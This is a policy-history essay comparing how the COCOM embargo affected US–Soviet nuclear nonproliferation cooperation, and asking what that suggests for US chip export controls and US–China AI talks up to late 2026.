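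In an earlier memorandum to Ford, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger supported the State Department for two reasons. First, the United States was trying to keep strict controls on computers, and a concession on tails, which mattered less, might help. Second, it was about to ask the same allies to coordinate their nuclear exports, and he thought they would be less willing if Washington overrode their interests in COCOM without a good security reason.

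Ford agreed in the second half of 1974. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 275*, Kissinger instructed officials to seek the return of all tails but authorised a compromise covering only those above 0.2 per cent. He also told them to keep nuclear discussions in COCOM cooperative, because the nonproliferation strategy depended on the other suppliers' help.

American diplomats were slow to use the compromise. In the third round of COCOM talks only Canada supported the United States, and even Canada would have exempted the Soviet Union. West Germany proposed almost exactly what Ford had authorised, but the American delegation did not support it. By September 1975 the tails had become part of a wider negotiation with France.

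### What France wanted in return

*Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council* gave Kissinger a list of three French requests before the suppliers' meeting that month. France wanted the United States to make COCOM exceptions for reactors easier to get and to stop insisting on the return of tails. It also objected to clauses in licensing contracts between American and French companies that gave Washington a say over French exports. American officials had promised to consider these requests sympathetically to secure France's attendance at the suppliers' talks. Elliott and Lodal expected the French to see concessions as part of what they would get in return for attending.

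France was considering selling the Soviet Union between 6 and 12 power reactors. American officials expected trouble in Congress when members learned the size of the sale.

On COCOM, Washington could offer France the rule it had already adopted for West Germany. It would still review each sale for sensitive technology, and it did not promise to approve the French sale. The Defense Department and the Energy Research and Development Administration did not want to discuss the West German decision with the French at all, because they feared raising French hopes.

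Elliott and Lodal also recommended offering the 0.2 per cent compromise on tails. On licences, they suggested a formal assurance that the United States would not use contract clauses to block a reactor sale it had approved in COCOM. If France still objected, Washington would explore replacing the clauses with an agreement between the two governments. Kissinger approved instructions along these lines for talks in Paris on 10 September, six days before the suppliers met in London.

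Elliott and Lodal did not know whether concessions would persuade France to accept mandatory supplier involvement in enrichment and reprocessing plants. That November, the guidelines left such involvement optional. The American concessions may have helped keep France in the talks, but they did not lead to stricter rules on this point.

France's behaviour in the two groups was more consistent than it looks. French officials did not want a COCOM for nuclear technology. Stewart found that they were willing to harmonise export conditions so that no supplier could win orders by being lax, but not to let others decide on French sales. They also sought confirmation that the guidelines would treat buyers inside and outside the NPT alike, whereas COCOM singled out buyers by political bloc.

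### Article IV and communist buyers

Article IV of the NPT gives parties the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful nuclear energy, and commits them to facilitating it. The Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies were all parties, yet COCOM kept its embargo on reactor exports to them, which looks hard to reconcile with that commitment.

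A country like Poland had renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, as the treaty required. But because it was allied with Moscow, it still needed the consent of every COCOM government to buy a Western reactor, even though Article IV makes no exception for members of rival alliances.

But the article does not oblige any government to approve a particular sale, and the word "possible" gives exporters wide discretion. COCOM's procedures also let members approve reactor sales to the Soviet bloc under IAEA safeguards, which Eastern European buyers already had to accept under the NPT.

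The working group cites Romania as its example. The United States had sold Romania a large research reactor, and American policy required safeguards on every such export. COCOM's embargo on reactors was therefore not a complete ban, even for a member of the Soviet alliance. The working group also took the sale as a sign that Washington had not previously worried much about technology leaking when a deal was mainly for hardware.

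One research reactor is limited evidence, however. It was not a commercial power station, and Romania's independence from Moscow gave the United States a political reason to help. Poland or East Germany might not have received the same treatment.

The Soviet Union had a stronger complaint than Romania, because Washington asked it to accept inspections that the treaty did not require. National Security Decision Memorandum 298 largely removed that complaint but still allowed for a possible veto over sensitive technology. Such a veto would have conflicted with Article IV more directly than the demand for inspections did, because the article covers technological information as well as equipment.

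The American officials who weighed the four options do not seem to have thought much about Article IV. Their lists of advantages and disadvantages include the risk of appearing to discriminate over inspections, but not the article. The Soviet leaders likewise defended their exemption from inspections and, in the American accounts, did not claim a right to buy the reactor. COCOM's embargo fit poorly with the spirit of Article IV, but the article's wording was loose enough for Washington to maintain both.

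### How separate the two policies were

American officials handled the embargo and nonproliferation policy together. The same working group prepared the papers on the Kaliningrad reactor, the French requests and the suppliers' conference. At first Washington used its COCOM veto to press for wider inspections. Later it offered concessions in COCOM to help the suppliers' talks, so nonproliferation policy slightly loosened the embargo.

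These pressures came mainly from allies. West Germany wanted electricity for Berlin, France wanted to sell reactors, and several European governments wanted to stop paying to store depleted uranium. The Soviet Union would have gained from most of the concessions, but the United States made them to satisfy West Germany and France.

Moscow also does not appear to have made its help against proliferation conditional on the reactor sale. It agreed to attend the suppliers' conference within three months of refusing inspections, and it took part in the first meeting while the American veto was still in force. The working group thought Washington's position on the sale was unlikely to affect overall relations with Moscow much, even though Brezhnev had told Schmidt the project was important to him.

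This was a favourable case for keeping the two policies apart. The disputed items were a single power station and some depleted uranium, and the Soviet Union could manage without either. Washington could also drop its demand for inspections without losing information it needed for its own security.

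## What happened to nuclear cooperation when the embargo tightened

The disputes over the Kaliningrad reactor and the uranium tails took place during détente, when COCOM approved most of the requests it received. Cooperation faced a harder test after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when the committee stopped making exceptions to its general embargo for Soviet purchases. If the embargo seriously damaged nonproliferation cooperation, Washington and Moscow should have worked together less after 1980 and more once the embargo eased.

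### Three periods compared

The table separates the last two periods at November 1985, when President Reagan first met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

| Period | COCOM embargo | Nonproliferation cooperation | What stopped or stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Détente, to 1979 | Frequent exceptions | Suppliers' guidelines; pressure on South Africa and on West Germany's sale to Brazil | Full meetings of the suppliers' group, after 1977 |
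| 1980 to November 1985 | No exceptions for Soviet purchases under the general embargo; new controls on robotics, software and chipmaking equipment | Five rounds of formal bilateral talks from December 1982; joint work at the 1985 NPT Review Conference | Reactor-safety exchanges; arms control talks, from late 1983 to early 1985 |
| November 1985 to 1991 | No exceptions until 1989; a much shorter list agreed in 1990 | North Korea joins the NPT under Soviet pressure; the suppliers' group reconvenes in 1991 | Nothing comparable; reactor-safety exchanges resume |

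Relations began to improve in 1985, but the embargo did not ease until about four years later. That gap makes it possible to partly separate the embargo's effects from those of the wider political climate.

### South Africa and Brazil, 1977

On 6 August 1977 the Soviet government told Washington that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and urged it to intervene. A Soviet satellite had photographed the site in early July. In their War on the Rocks article, Potter and Bidgood suggest that Moscow knew where to look because it had a spy in the South African navy, so sharing the information put a valuable source at risk. American intelligence confirmed the report, and the United States and several allies pressed South Africa to declare that its nuclear programme was peaceful. South Africa gave the assurance and halted its test preparations, but it continued its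 weapons programme and later built six bombs.

Washington may already have known about the site. Bidgood notes that the United States had its own photographs from 4 July, a month before the Soviet message. It is not clear when American analysts studied them, or what drew their attention to that stretch of desert. Even if the analysts found the site before Moscow did, the message showed that the Soviet Union wanted to stop the test and would work with the United States to do it.

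The two governments cooperated even though their arms control talks had stalled and they were competing for influence in the Horn of Africa. The Soviet press accused the West of helping South Africa develop a nuclear bomb, but Soviet diplomats worked closely with the Americans in private. An American ambassador called Foreign Minister Gromyko's remarks at the United Nations "careful and moderate". Washington, for its part, risked setbacks to its diplomacy over Rhodesia and Namibia.

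The same year, Moscow backed American objections to West Germany's nuclear deal with Brazil. Aleksandr Kolbin describes this in a chapter of Orlov and Semenov's *Russia-U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2021), using a report by Brazil's ambassador in Bonn. Valentin Falin, the Soviet ambassador in Bonn, advised the West Germans to take the American objections seriously. Like the Americans, he objected to the export of enrichment and reprocessing plants but not of reactors. Soviet newspapers did not mention Falin's advice, because Moscow did not want developing countries to see the Soviet Union as America's partner in denying them technology.

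According to Kolbin, Moscow also hoped that supporting Washington over Brazil would improve the chances of concluding SALT II. Soviet help against proliferation was therefore linked to the rest of the US–Soviet relationship, and Moscow could also have withheld it to protest the embargo.

### The consultations of the 1980s

Potter (2009) writes that American and Soviet officials of ambassadorial rank met every six months from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s to discuss nonproliferation. Documents from the time broadly support this account but suggest that the meetings were less regular in the early 1980s.

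Two State Department cables in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear* folder on the Soviet Union describe how the talks resumed under Reagan. In February 1981, about a year after the embargo tightened, Soviet officials met American officials during an IAEA board meeting and made detailed proposals for bringing more countries into the NPT, controlling nuclear exports and strengthening the IAEA. The Soviets later complained that Washington had been slow to respond. On 5 December 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig asked the American ambassador in Moscow to tell Gromyko that the United States wanted to strengthen cooperation. Haig planned further talks for February 1982, but the formal series did not begin until that December. The cables do not explain the delay, but one reason may have been that Poland's government imposed martial law eight days after Haig's message.

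Officials held the third round in Vienna in February 1984 and scheduled the fourth to begin in Moscow that November, according to *U.S.-Russia for N-talks* (1984), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The fifth took four days in Helsinki in April 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Non-Proliferation Treaty Talks End on Successful Note*. The five rounds took place over 28 months, about seven months apart. When the two governments agreed on the fourth round, all their other negotiations on nuclear weapons had been suspended for nearly a year.

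For the first round, the Americans proposed separate working groups on international safeguards and export controls. The export group would discuss the trigger list and dual-use goods. In the same year that Washington got COCOM to review the embargo on dual-use goods, it therefore also proposed discussing with Moscow how to keep them from would-be nuclear powers.

Haig's cable reports that the Soviet Union had suggested reconvening the suppliers' group to expand its guidelines. The United States and the other main Western suppliers declined because they expected developing countries to accuse them of discrimination. By 1981, then, the reluctance to meet no longer came mainly from France. The Soviet proposal also suggests that Moscow was not trying to punish the West for the embargo by cooperating less on nuclear exports.

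The two governments disagreed mainly about countries friendly to Moscow. The Soviet Union was Libya's principal foreign nuclear supplier, and Washington wanted it to take back the highly enriched spent fuel from Libya's research reactor at Tajura. The State Department also thought Moscow was doing too little to restrain India and could press Cuba harder to join the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. The embargo probably did not cause these disagreements, since Moscow had also avoided criticising India in 1974, when COCOM was approving exceptions freely.

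### The 1985 Review Conference

The NPT's parties meet every five years to review the treaty. Their 1980 conference ended without an agreed final document, a few months after COCOM tightened the embargo. An August 1985 CIA intelligence assessment, *The 1985 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference*, attributes the failure to a quarrel between industrialised and developing countries. Many developing countries believed the nuclear powers were not meeting their obligations under the treaty.

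In bilateral talks in 1984 and 1985, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to emphasise the treaty's security benefits for all countries and to avoid polemics at the next conference. The Soviet Union also helped settle procedural questions at a preparatory meeting in April 1985.

This cooperation had limits. Moscow rejected an American suggestion to issue a joint statement supporting the treaty before the conference. It also announced that it would stop nuclear testing from 6 August and invited the United States to do the same. The CIA thought the announcement was partly meant to turn criticism towards Washington, which had refused since 1982 to resume talks on a comprehensive test ban. The agency expected Soviet diplomats to encourage such criticism discreetly if other countries raised it.

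The dispute over a test ban nearly wrecked the conference. The Soviet Union and many other delegations wanted a ban, so a vote could have left the United States isolated. But according to Science for Peace, a Canadian organisation, the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a vote and reach consensus, out of solidarity with the United States on nonproliferation. Lewis Dunn, the American ambassador to the conference, and Alfonso García Robles of Mexico negotiated a compromise, and the conference adopted a final declaration by consensus.

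The Soviet Union could easily have embarrassed the United States in 1985, and it had complaints about American policy well beyond the embargo. Its preference for consensus is good evidence that it put the treaty ahead of a propaganda victory, though the testing announcement showed that it had not given up propaganda altogether.

### The exchanges that stopped

American and Soviet experts had also been sharing information on nuclear reactor safety. Those exchanges ended after the invasion of Afghanistan, according to *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, a short history by the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American civilian reactors. Discussions restarted only after the November 1985 summit.

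The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 gave both governments a stronger reason to talk. But when an NRC team toured Soviet plants in March 1987, Soviet experts showed little enthusiasm for formal cooperation. In Washington, military representatives strongly opposed it. One NRC official remembered an officer standing on a chair at a meeting to warn that the negotiators were ruining their grandchildren's lives. Reagan and Gorbachev jointly called for an agreement in December 1987, and officials signed one in April 1988 that set up ten working groups.

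The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to resume reactor-safety exchanges while COCOM's no-exceptions policy was still in force. This suggests that the invasion of Afghanistan, rather than the embargo, had ended them. It also helped that exchanging safety information did not require the Soviet Union to buy equipment that COCOM controlled.

The reactor exchanges were easier for Washington to give up than the nonproliferation talks. Before Chernobyl, Washington could suspend the exchanges to show disapproval with little apparent harm to American security. Refusing to discuss Pakistan, Libya or the IAEA would have made it harder for the United States to prevent proliferation, which it wanted to do however badly the Soviet Union behaved elsewhere.

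### How much the comparison can prove

The comparison rests on one clear tightening of the embargo. At the same time, the invasion soured relations, a more hostile American administration took office and the 1985 conference approached. The invasion and the embargo were both likely to reduce cooperation, so its continuation is fairly strong evidence that neither was enough to end it. But the approaching conference gave both governments a reason to talk more, which could have hidden some damage from the embargo.

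The tightening was also modest, because COCOM had allowed little trade through exceptions and the new policy affected only part of it. The Soviet Union might have responded very differently to a ban on something its economy depended on.

The suppliers' group is a poor measure of the embargo's effect on cooperation, because its full meetings stopped before 1980 for other reasons. The written record is also mostly American. If Soviet leaders withheld intelligence or chose not to press a client because they resented the embargo, American cables would probably not show it. The evidence shows that cooperation survived, but it can't rule out that the embargo harmed it.

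### Why the cooperation survived

The best-supported explanation is that both governments wanted to stop particular countries from getting nuclear weapons. It also mattered that they could do this with little sacrifice to their own forces, and that Moscow did not need anything COCOM withheld to do it.

The 1982 article *The U.S. and Soviet Stakes in Nuclear Nonproliferation* warned that the two countries' shared interest was not necessarily equal and might not survive the tension after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Cooperation survived, but the warning about unequal interests was sound. Kolbin quotes a 1982 American intelligence estimate that proliferation complicated Washington's relations with nearly every country of concern, whereas Moscow had less at stake in most of them.

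That imbalance helps explain where the Soviet Union was helpful. South Africa, Brazil and West Germany were not its friends, so it lost little by pressing them. India was a friend, and Moscow largely left it alone. A Hungarian diplomatic telegram from 1987, which Kolbin also cites, reports a Soviet view that an Indian bomb could ease the burden of facing four other nuclear powers.

North Korea fits this pattern less well. It joined the NPT in December 1985, apparently because the Soviet Union pressed it to at Washington's urging. Moscow was restraining an ally, but it also had something to gain. It agreed to supply North Korea with a power reactor under safeguards, and the CIA thought it hoped to win influence there at China's expense.

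**Independence from Western technology.** The Soviet Union could build its own nuclear weapons, so the embargo did not threaten the arsenal whose special status the NPT protected. Because this was true in all three periods, comparing them cannot directly show how much it mattered. Haig's instructions to his ambassador offer a little evidence, since they prepared him for Soviet complaints about Israel, South Africa and Pakistan but not about COCOM. However, Haig may have covered the embargo in separate guidance.

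Nonproliferation talks did not require either superpower to open its own weapons programme to inspection. Proposals that required such access quickly ran into trouble. In 1985 the United States invited Soviet experts to measure an American nuclear test. According to a memorandum in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that Washington might have to restrict the visitors' equipment to prevent spying. The Soviet Union could reasonably have taken such restrictions as a sign of bad faith.

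Moscow agreed in 1985 to let the IAEA inspect 29 power reactors and four research reactors, but these were civilian and the arrangement was voluntary. By 1987, when relations had improved greatly, the two governments also accepted intrusive inspections in a treaty banning their intermediate-range missiles. The absence of demands for intrusive inspections probably mattered most in the early 1980s, when neither government trusted the other enough to accept them.

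The nonproliferation talks were easier to continue while other negotiations were suspended because they had their own delegations, and officials could often meet quietly around IAEA sessions. But the separation was incomplete, since the same American working group had handled both COCOM disputes and the suppliers' conference in the 1970s. The reactor-safety exchanges were suspended even though they had their own technical specialists. Andronik Petrosyants, who headed the Soviet atomic energy committee, led the Soviet side in Helsinki during that suspension and helped revive the exchanges after Chernobyl.

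The Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev credited "deep mutual trust" with his American counterpart, George Bunn, for solving problems in the NPT talks. Potter and Bidgood recount that the two men settled the scope of IAEA inspections during a hike near Geneva. Timerbaev later worked on the suppliers' guidelines and the 1985 conference, so the experience he gained in the NPT talks remained in use for decades.

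Kolbin is more doubtful about the role of individuals. He argues that before 1985 the Soviet leadership made these decisions collectively, through a group drawn from the Politburo, the KGB, the foreign and defence ministries and the military-industrial commission. Both accounts can be right, because trusted negotiators could find wording that their governments would accept but did not decide whether those governments wanted an agreement. Trust was scarce outside the negotiating rooms. Anatoly Torkunov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington in the 1980s, recalls American acquaintances leaving their office doors open so that secretaries could hear the conversation.

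Kolbin argues that cooperation worked best when the two powers had roughly equal means of solving a proliferation problem. This fits the 1970s and 1980s, when each had clients and exports that the other could not control, but it fits the 1990s poorly.

### After the Cold War

Russia was at its weakest in the 1990s, yet it let the United States help secure its nuclear weapons and material. In a chapter of Bidgood and Potter's *End of an Era* (2021), Matthew Bunn calls this work a remarkable example of cooperation in a sensitive area of national security. The work began in 1991 and lasted until 2014, when Russia seized Crimea.

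By then, cooperation elsewhere had long been uneven. Potter argued in 2009 that it had in some respects gone backwards since the Cold War, even though COCOM had closed in 1994. The two governments disagreed more about which countries were dangerous, the agencies that championed nonproliferation had lost influence, and senior officials no longer had a regular forum for discussing the subject.

Cooperation later broke down even though several of the Cold War conditions still held, so those conditions were not enough by themselves. Russia still builds its own nuclear weapons, and the NPT still does not subject them to inspection. A general interest in nonproliferation does not seem to be enough either. PIR Center's *Dialogue on Nuclear Nonproliferation under Trump Administration* (2025), a Russian account, argues that both governments still want to prevent proliferation and have good reason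 to keep the issue separate from their other disputes. Bidgood and Potter agree that the two countries' interests still overlap, but caution that this "does not guarantee cooperation".

The importance of regular meetings and personal trust is harder to judge. Bidgood and Potter say that fewer working-level contacts have made it harder for officials to build trust and understand each other's concerns. But governments hold fewer meetings when they want to do less together, so the loss of contact could be partly a result of the breakdown in cooperation. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows that Russia and the United States could work together on a difficult case without the routine consultations of the 1980s.

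The clearest change was in Russia's interest in restraining Iran and North Korea. The Quincy Institute's brief describes Russia as a leading partner in the Iran agreement and in UN sanctions on North Korea. This cooperation began to falter after the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018, and largely collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia came to rely on Iranian and North Korean weapons for the war, and became much less willing to pressure either country.

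This also suggests that an embargo could damage cooperation even if the target does not deliberately retaliate. A country cut off from some suppliers may turn to others, including states it was helping to restrain. COCOM did not have this effect on Soviet nuclear policy, because the Soviet Union did not depend on would-be nuclear powers to replace what the West withheld.

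## US chip controls and US–China talks on AI since 2022

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and officials from the two countries have been discussing AI since May 2024. Neither policy has ended the other, but the talks have not yet produced anything as binding as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Four years of changing rules

AI companies train and run their models on large numbers of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and Taiwanese factories make them. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips, and it planned to refuse most applications. Nvidia then designed slower chips for its Chinese customers. A year later the department extended its restrictions to those chips, and Nvidia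 produced an even slower one, the H20.

The second Trump administration first tightened and then loosened controls on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell the H20 there. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. That December, President Trump announced that China could also buy the H200, a much faster chip, with the government taking 25 per cent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its policy to consider such sales case by case.

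Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, which belongs to Nvidia's second tier, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The government has also given up a much broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which would have set licence requirements for chip sales across the world. The Trump administration declined to enforce it after industry and allies protested. It repealed most of the rule in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The repeal also removed a specific control on exporting model weights, the numbers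 that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without paying to train it, so weights are about as close as AI comes to the know-how that the Bucy task force wanted to protect.

### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them in another country. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces a rule meant to stop this. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

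Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. It defines "significant" by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is

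1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The threshold is 12 million, or about 760 H200s. That is a small part of a large AI data centre, so the rule leaves Chinese customers room for modest projects but not for training the most advanced models. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, which makes it harder for an operator to stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

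The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Under another change, factories that make chips to other companies' designs must presume that an advanced chip is for a data centre and so needs a licence. They now have fewer ways to show otherwise unless the customer is an approved designer.

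### No committee and no veto

COCOM's members kept a common list, and any of them could block another's sale. The US chip controls have neither feature. The United States writes its own rules and applies them to foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, which covers some goods made abroad with American technology or software. For advanced computing chips, this rule applies whatever the destination. The November controls also cover foreign-made servers that contain an American chip, however small the chip's share of the server's value.

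Washington also claimed authority over re-exports in COCOM's time, which its allies resented, but it used that authority to supplement a common embargo. Much of the current effort to deny China chips depends on that authority. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the equipment makers Tokyo Electron and ASML, have adopted national controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the second Trump administration has also pressed both governments to stop these companies from servicing their machines in China. American controls also apply to exports from South Korea and Taiwan.

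The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded COCOM in 1996, cannot fill the gap. It keeps a list of sensitive goods, but each member decides whether to sell them. China is not a member, and the members have never agreed to target it. Russia is a member and has obstructed updates to the list.

Because US allies have no veto over its chip controls, Washington can change them quickly. Trump needed no foreign government's consent to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. This makes it easier for Washington to offer China concessions, but harder for its allies to predict which policy they will be supporting next year.

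### A harder target than the Soviet Union

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno expect controls on China to achieve less than COCOM did. The Soviet Union got hold of much of the technology it wanted but used it badly. They argue that Chinese companies are obtaining restricted technology, using it and improving on it. Their main example is Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company that the first Trump administration cut off from American chips. Huawei developed its own operating system, branched out into new products and came back "arguably stronger".

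China is far more involved in world trade than the Soviet Union was. Compared with the United States, American allies in Europe and East Asia have more to lose from a break with China, and many see it as less of a military threat. Lind and Mastanduno therefore expect disputes like those that divided COCOM to return as the controls expand.

They are confident that the controls will grow. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had promised a "small yard" of restricted technology with a high fence around it. COCOM's founders also wanted narrow controls, but its list expanded because civilian technology had military uses, Washington used the embargo to punish Soviet conduct, and American politicians competed to look tough. Since 2022 the chip controls have spread to slower chips and rented computing power, but the H200 decision and the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule loosened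 them substantially. The record so far suggests that the controls are unstable rather than steadily growing.

Defenders of the controls argue that China depends, at a few steps in chip production, on imported equipment that the United States and its allies control. Observers cited by Lind and Mastanduno report that the controls have left Chinese chipmakers short of equipment and limited their output of usable chips. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said that the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money, was holding his company back. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that cheaper training methods made chips more valuable, because companies would spend the savings on training better models.

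Both sides could be partly right. The historian Chris Miller, whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, says that even the best controls can only "throw sand in the gears". Defenders of the controls think the resulting delay is worth the trouble. Lind and Mastanduno reply that China can still develop capabilities good enough to compete, as the Soviet Union did with weaker technology.

The low number of Chinese orders for the H200 is hard to interpret. Bessent attributes it to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. If he is right, the Chinese government may be accepting slower progress now in return for independence later. But low sales inside China do not show that demand has disappeared, since Washington tightened the rules on overseas data centres because it believed Chinese companies were still using American chips there.

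### Learning from American models

Chip controls also do little to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

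Chinese officials had already answered the charge in talks in July, reportedly by defending distillation as a standard technique. According to Reuters, one American official said that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the American official is right, a Chinese company can benefit from computing power that an American rival paid for, without owning or renting the chips itself. Xi Jinping still came to Washington for a state visit two weeks after the accusation, and he left with an agreement on AI talks.

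### The diplomatic record

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. In his 1981 instructions, by contrast, Haig had not anticipated a Soviet complaint about COCOM.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to give up much to agree to this, since neither is known to have wanted to hand the decision to AI. The two governments published no means of checking compliance.

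In May 2026, Trump became the first American president to visit Beijing since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit says the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Heritage Foundation (2026) lists this phrase among the main results, along with a shared position on Iran's nuclear programme, Chinese purchases of American aircraft and farm goods, and new boards for trade and investment. It lists no AI agreement. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports in looser terms that the leaders' meetings in May and September produced agreements that included better communication on AI risks.

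The September summit in Washington went further. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China's official list, records that the two governments decided to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published nearly identical wording, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese text. However, the American version uses "super intelligence" throughout, a term the White House announced both sides had agreed to use, while the Chinese version still uses "AI".

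Bessent wants the channel to let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. Some people compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other. Nearly two months after the summit, neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

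Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced what would be their most substantial understanding on AI. He said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. He also said competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding.

The Chinese account is vaguer. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, 杨 and 王 (2026) report that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to them, Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm goods and energy. They mention an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, but none on military AI. Bessent may have been describing something the leaders said in private, but until the two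 governments publish a common text, it is unclear what China thinks it agreed to.

### Who conducts the talks

US–China talks on AI are more closely tied to other business than the US–Soviet nonproliferation talks were. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions held before the September summit as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Bessent used those meetings to press for the incident channel.

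His department also helped write the latest embargo, the November rule, which the Commerce Department's announcement describes as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This could help the two policies fit together, but it also makes it easier for either government to treat AI safety as another item to bargain over in trade talks.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say

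China's foreign ministry condemned the November rule the day after the United States filed it. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it went against understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Neither ministry threatened to leave the AI talks.

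Chinese leaders have also included their objection to chip controls in their proposals for international AI rules. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. In a July 2025 speech, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and complained of a chip shortage. Moscow did not ask for access to Western computers in return for upholding the NPT, and Beijing has not made chips a formal condition of cooperation on AI. But Beijing could cite these texts to argue that an embargo violates the principles on which it wants to base an agreement.

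Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that she regretted that US–China relations were getting worse as the science advanced, and that this was hurting efforts to manage the risks together. The general loss of goodwill she described could weaken cooperation even if China never used the talks to retaliate against the chip controls.

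Some of the obstacles to an agreement are on the US side. At the Shenzhen meetings, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi can more easily support an international agreement while the US is refusing one, so his statements are weak evidence of the terms China would accept.

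### Rare earths

China can respond to an embargo with one of its own. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. In October it announced much wider controls, including on some foreign-made goods that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths. China was claiming authority over goods made and sold abroad, as the US does under its foreign direct product rule.

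The two governments reached a truce within weeks. China suspended the October measures for a year but kept the April licensing system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) reports a broader commitment than China had made, to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. The United States in turn delayed an export rule against affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business's *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

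That exchange shows that Chinese pressure could win concessions on American export controls, although it did not get the chip controls removed. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interprets Chinese diplomacy in May 2026 partly as an attempt to prolong the truce and prevent new export controls. The governments later extended the truce to 10 January 2027, but Washington issued the rule on rented computing power before that date. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the November meetings produced no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology.

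### Talks and commitments

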